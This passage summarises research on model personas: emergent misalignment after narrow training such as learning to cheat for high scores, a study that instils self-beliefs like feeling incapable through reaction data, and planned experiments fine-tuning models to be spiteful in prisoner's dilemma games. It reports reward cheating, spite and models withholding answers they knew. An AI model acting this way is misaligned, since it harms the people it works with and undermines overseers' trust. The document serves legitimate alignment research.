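*A Case for Model Persona Research*, by researchers at the center, describes a persona as a collection of tendencies that occur together. If people who boast in the training text also tend to hold grudges, a model may learn to associate the two traits. Training it to boast could then make it more vengeful, even if no training example mentioned revenge.

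One reason to take this idea seriously is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in many unrelated situations. According to the center's researchers, this has happened after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences and after models learned to get high scores by cheating. They think the narrow training brings out a toxic persona that the model had already learned from text.

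Narrow training can also spread a more specific trait. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set of reactions took the viewpoint of someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as being incapable, unlovable or worthy. Words that named the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the replies.

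The researchers then tested the models on situations unlike those in training, such as how a person copes with problems or explains events. Each situation came with six possible replies, one for each belief. Before training, the models chose the reply expressing the relevant belief in 16.7 percent of cases on average, as they would by chance. After training, they chose it in 31 to 41 percent. Training on emotionally neutral replies didn't have this effect.

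Models trained to react like someone who felt incapable also answered "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously got right, at about three to six times the rate of models trained on the opposite belief. But training on beliefs didn't make the models harmful in general. They gave misaligned answers to at most 0.1 percent of open-ended questions, compared with 8.9 to 17.4 percent for models with emergent misalignment.

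Wu and colleagues didn't study revenge or spite, but their method would suit both. A researcher could train a model on a vengeful person's reactions to ordinary annoyances, with no mention of money or punishment, and then test whether the model pays to punish other players in a game. Higher punishment rates would support the idea that the model had learned a character. If the model also destroyed the points of partners who had done nothing wrong, vengefulness alone wouldn't explain the change.

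The center's researchers say the persona idea fits training on instructions better than reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. With enough reinforcement learning of that kind, a model may punish because punishment works, whatever character it began with. The researchers also acknowledge very advanced systems could have traits that don't go together the way human traits do.

Taylor's agenda describes plans to train models directly to be spiteful. Maxime Riché, a researcher at the center, would fine-tune a model to act spitefully in simple scenarios based on the prisoner's dilemma, then test it in other settings. In another version, the model would learn to act spitefully for a spiteful user, and Riché would test whether it still did so for other users. A third experiment would train a model to be rational and selfish in settings where that means being uncooperative, then test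 it in settings where self-interest might favor cooperation.

Lu and colleagues' experiment is close to the third of these, and its results show why the tests need more than one game. A model trained on spiteful choices might learn to value a partner's loss, or it might learn only to pick the uncooperative option. Both lessons lead to the same choice in the prisoner's dilemma, but they would lead to different choices in a game where the cooperative option hurts the partner more than the uncooperative one does.
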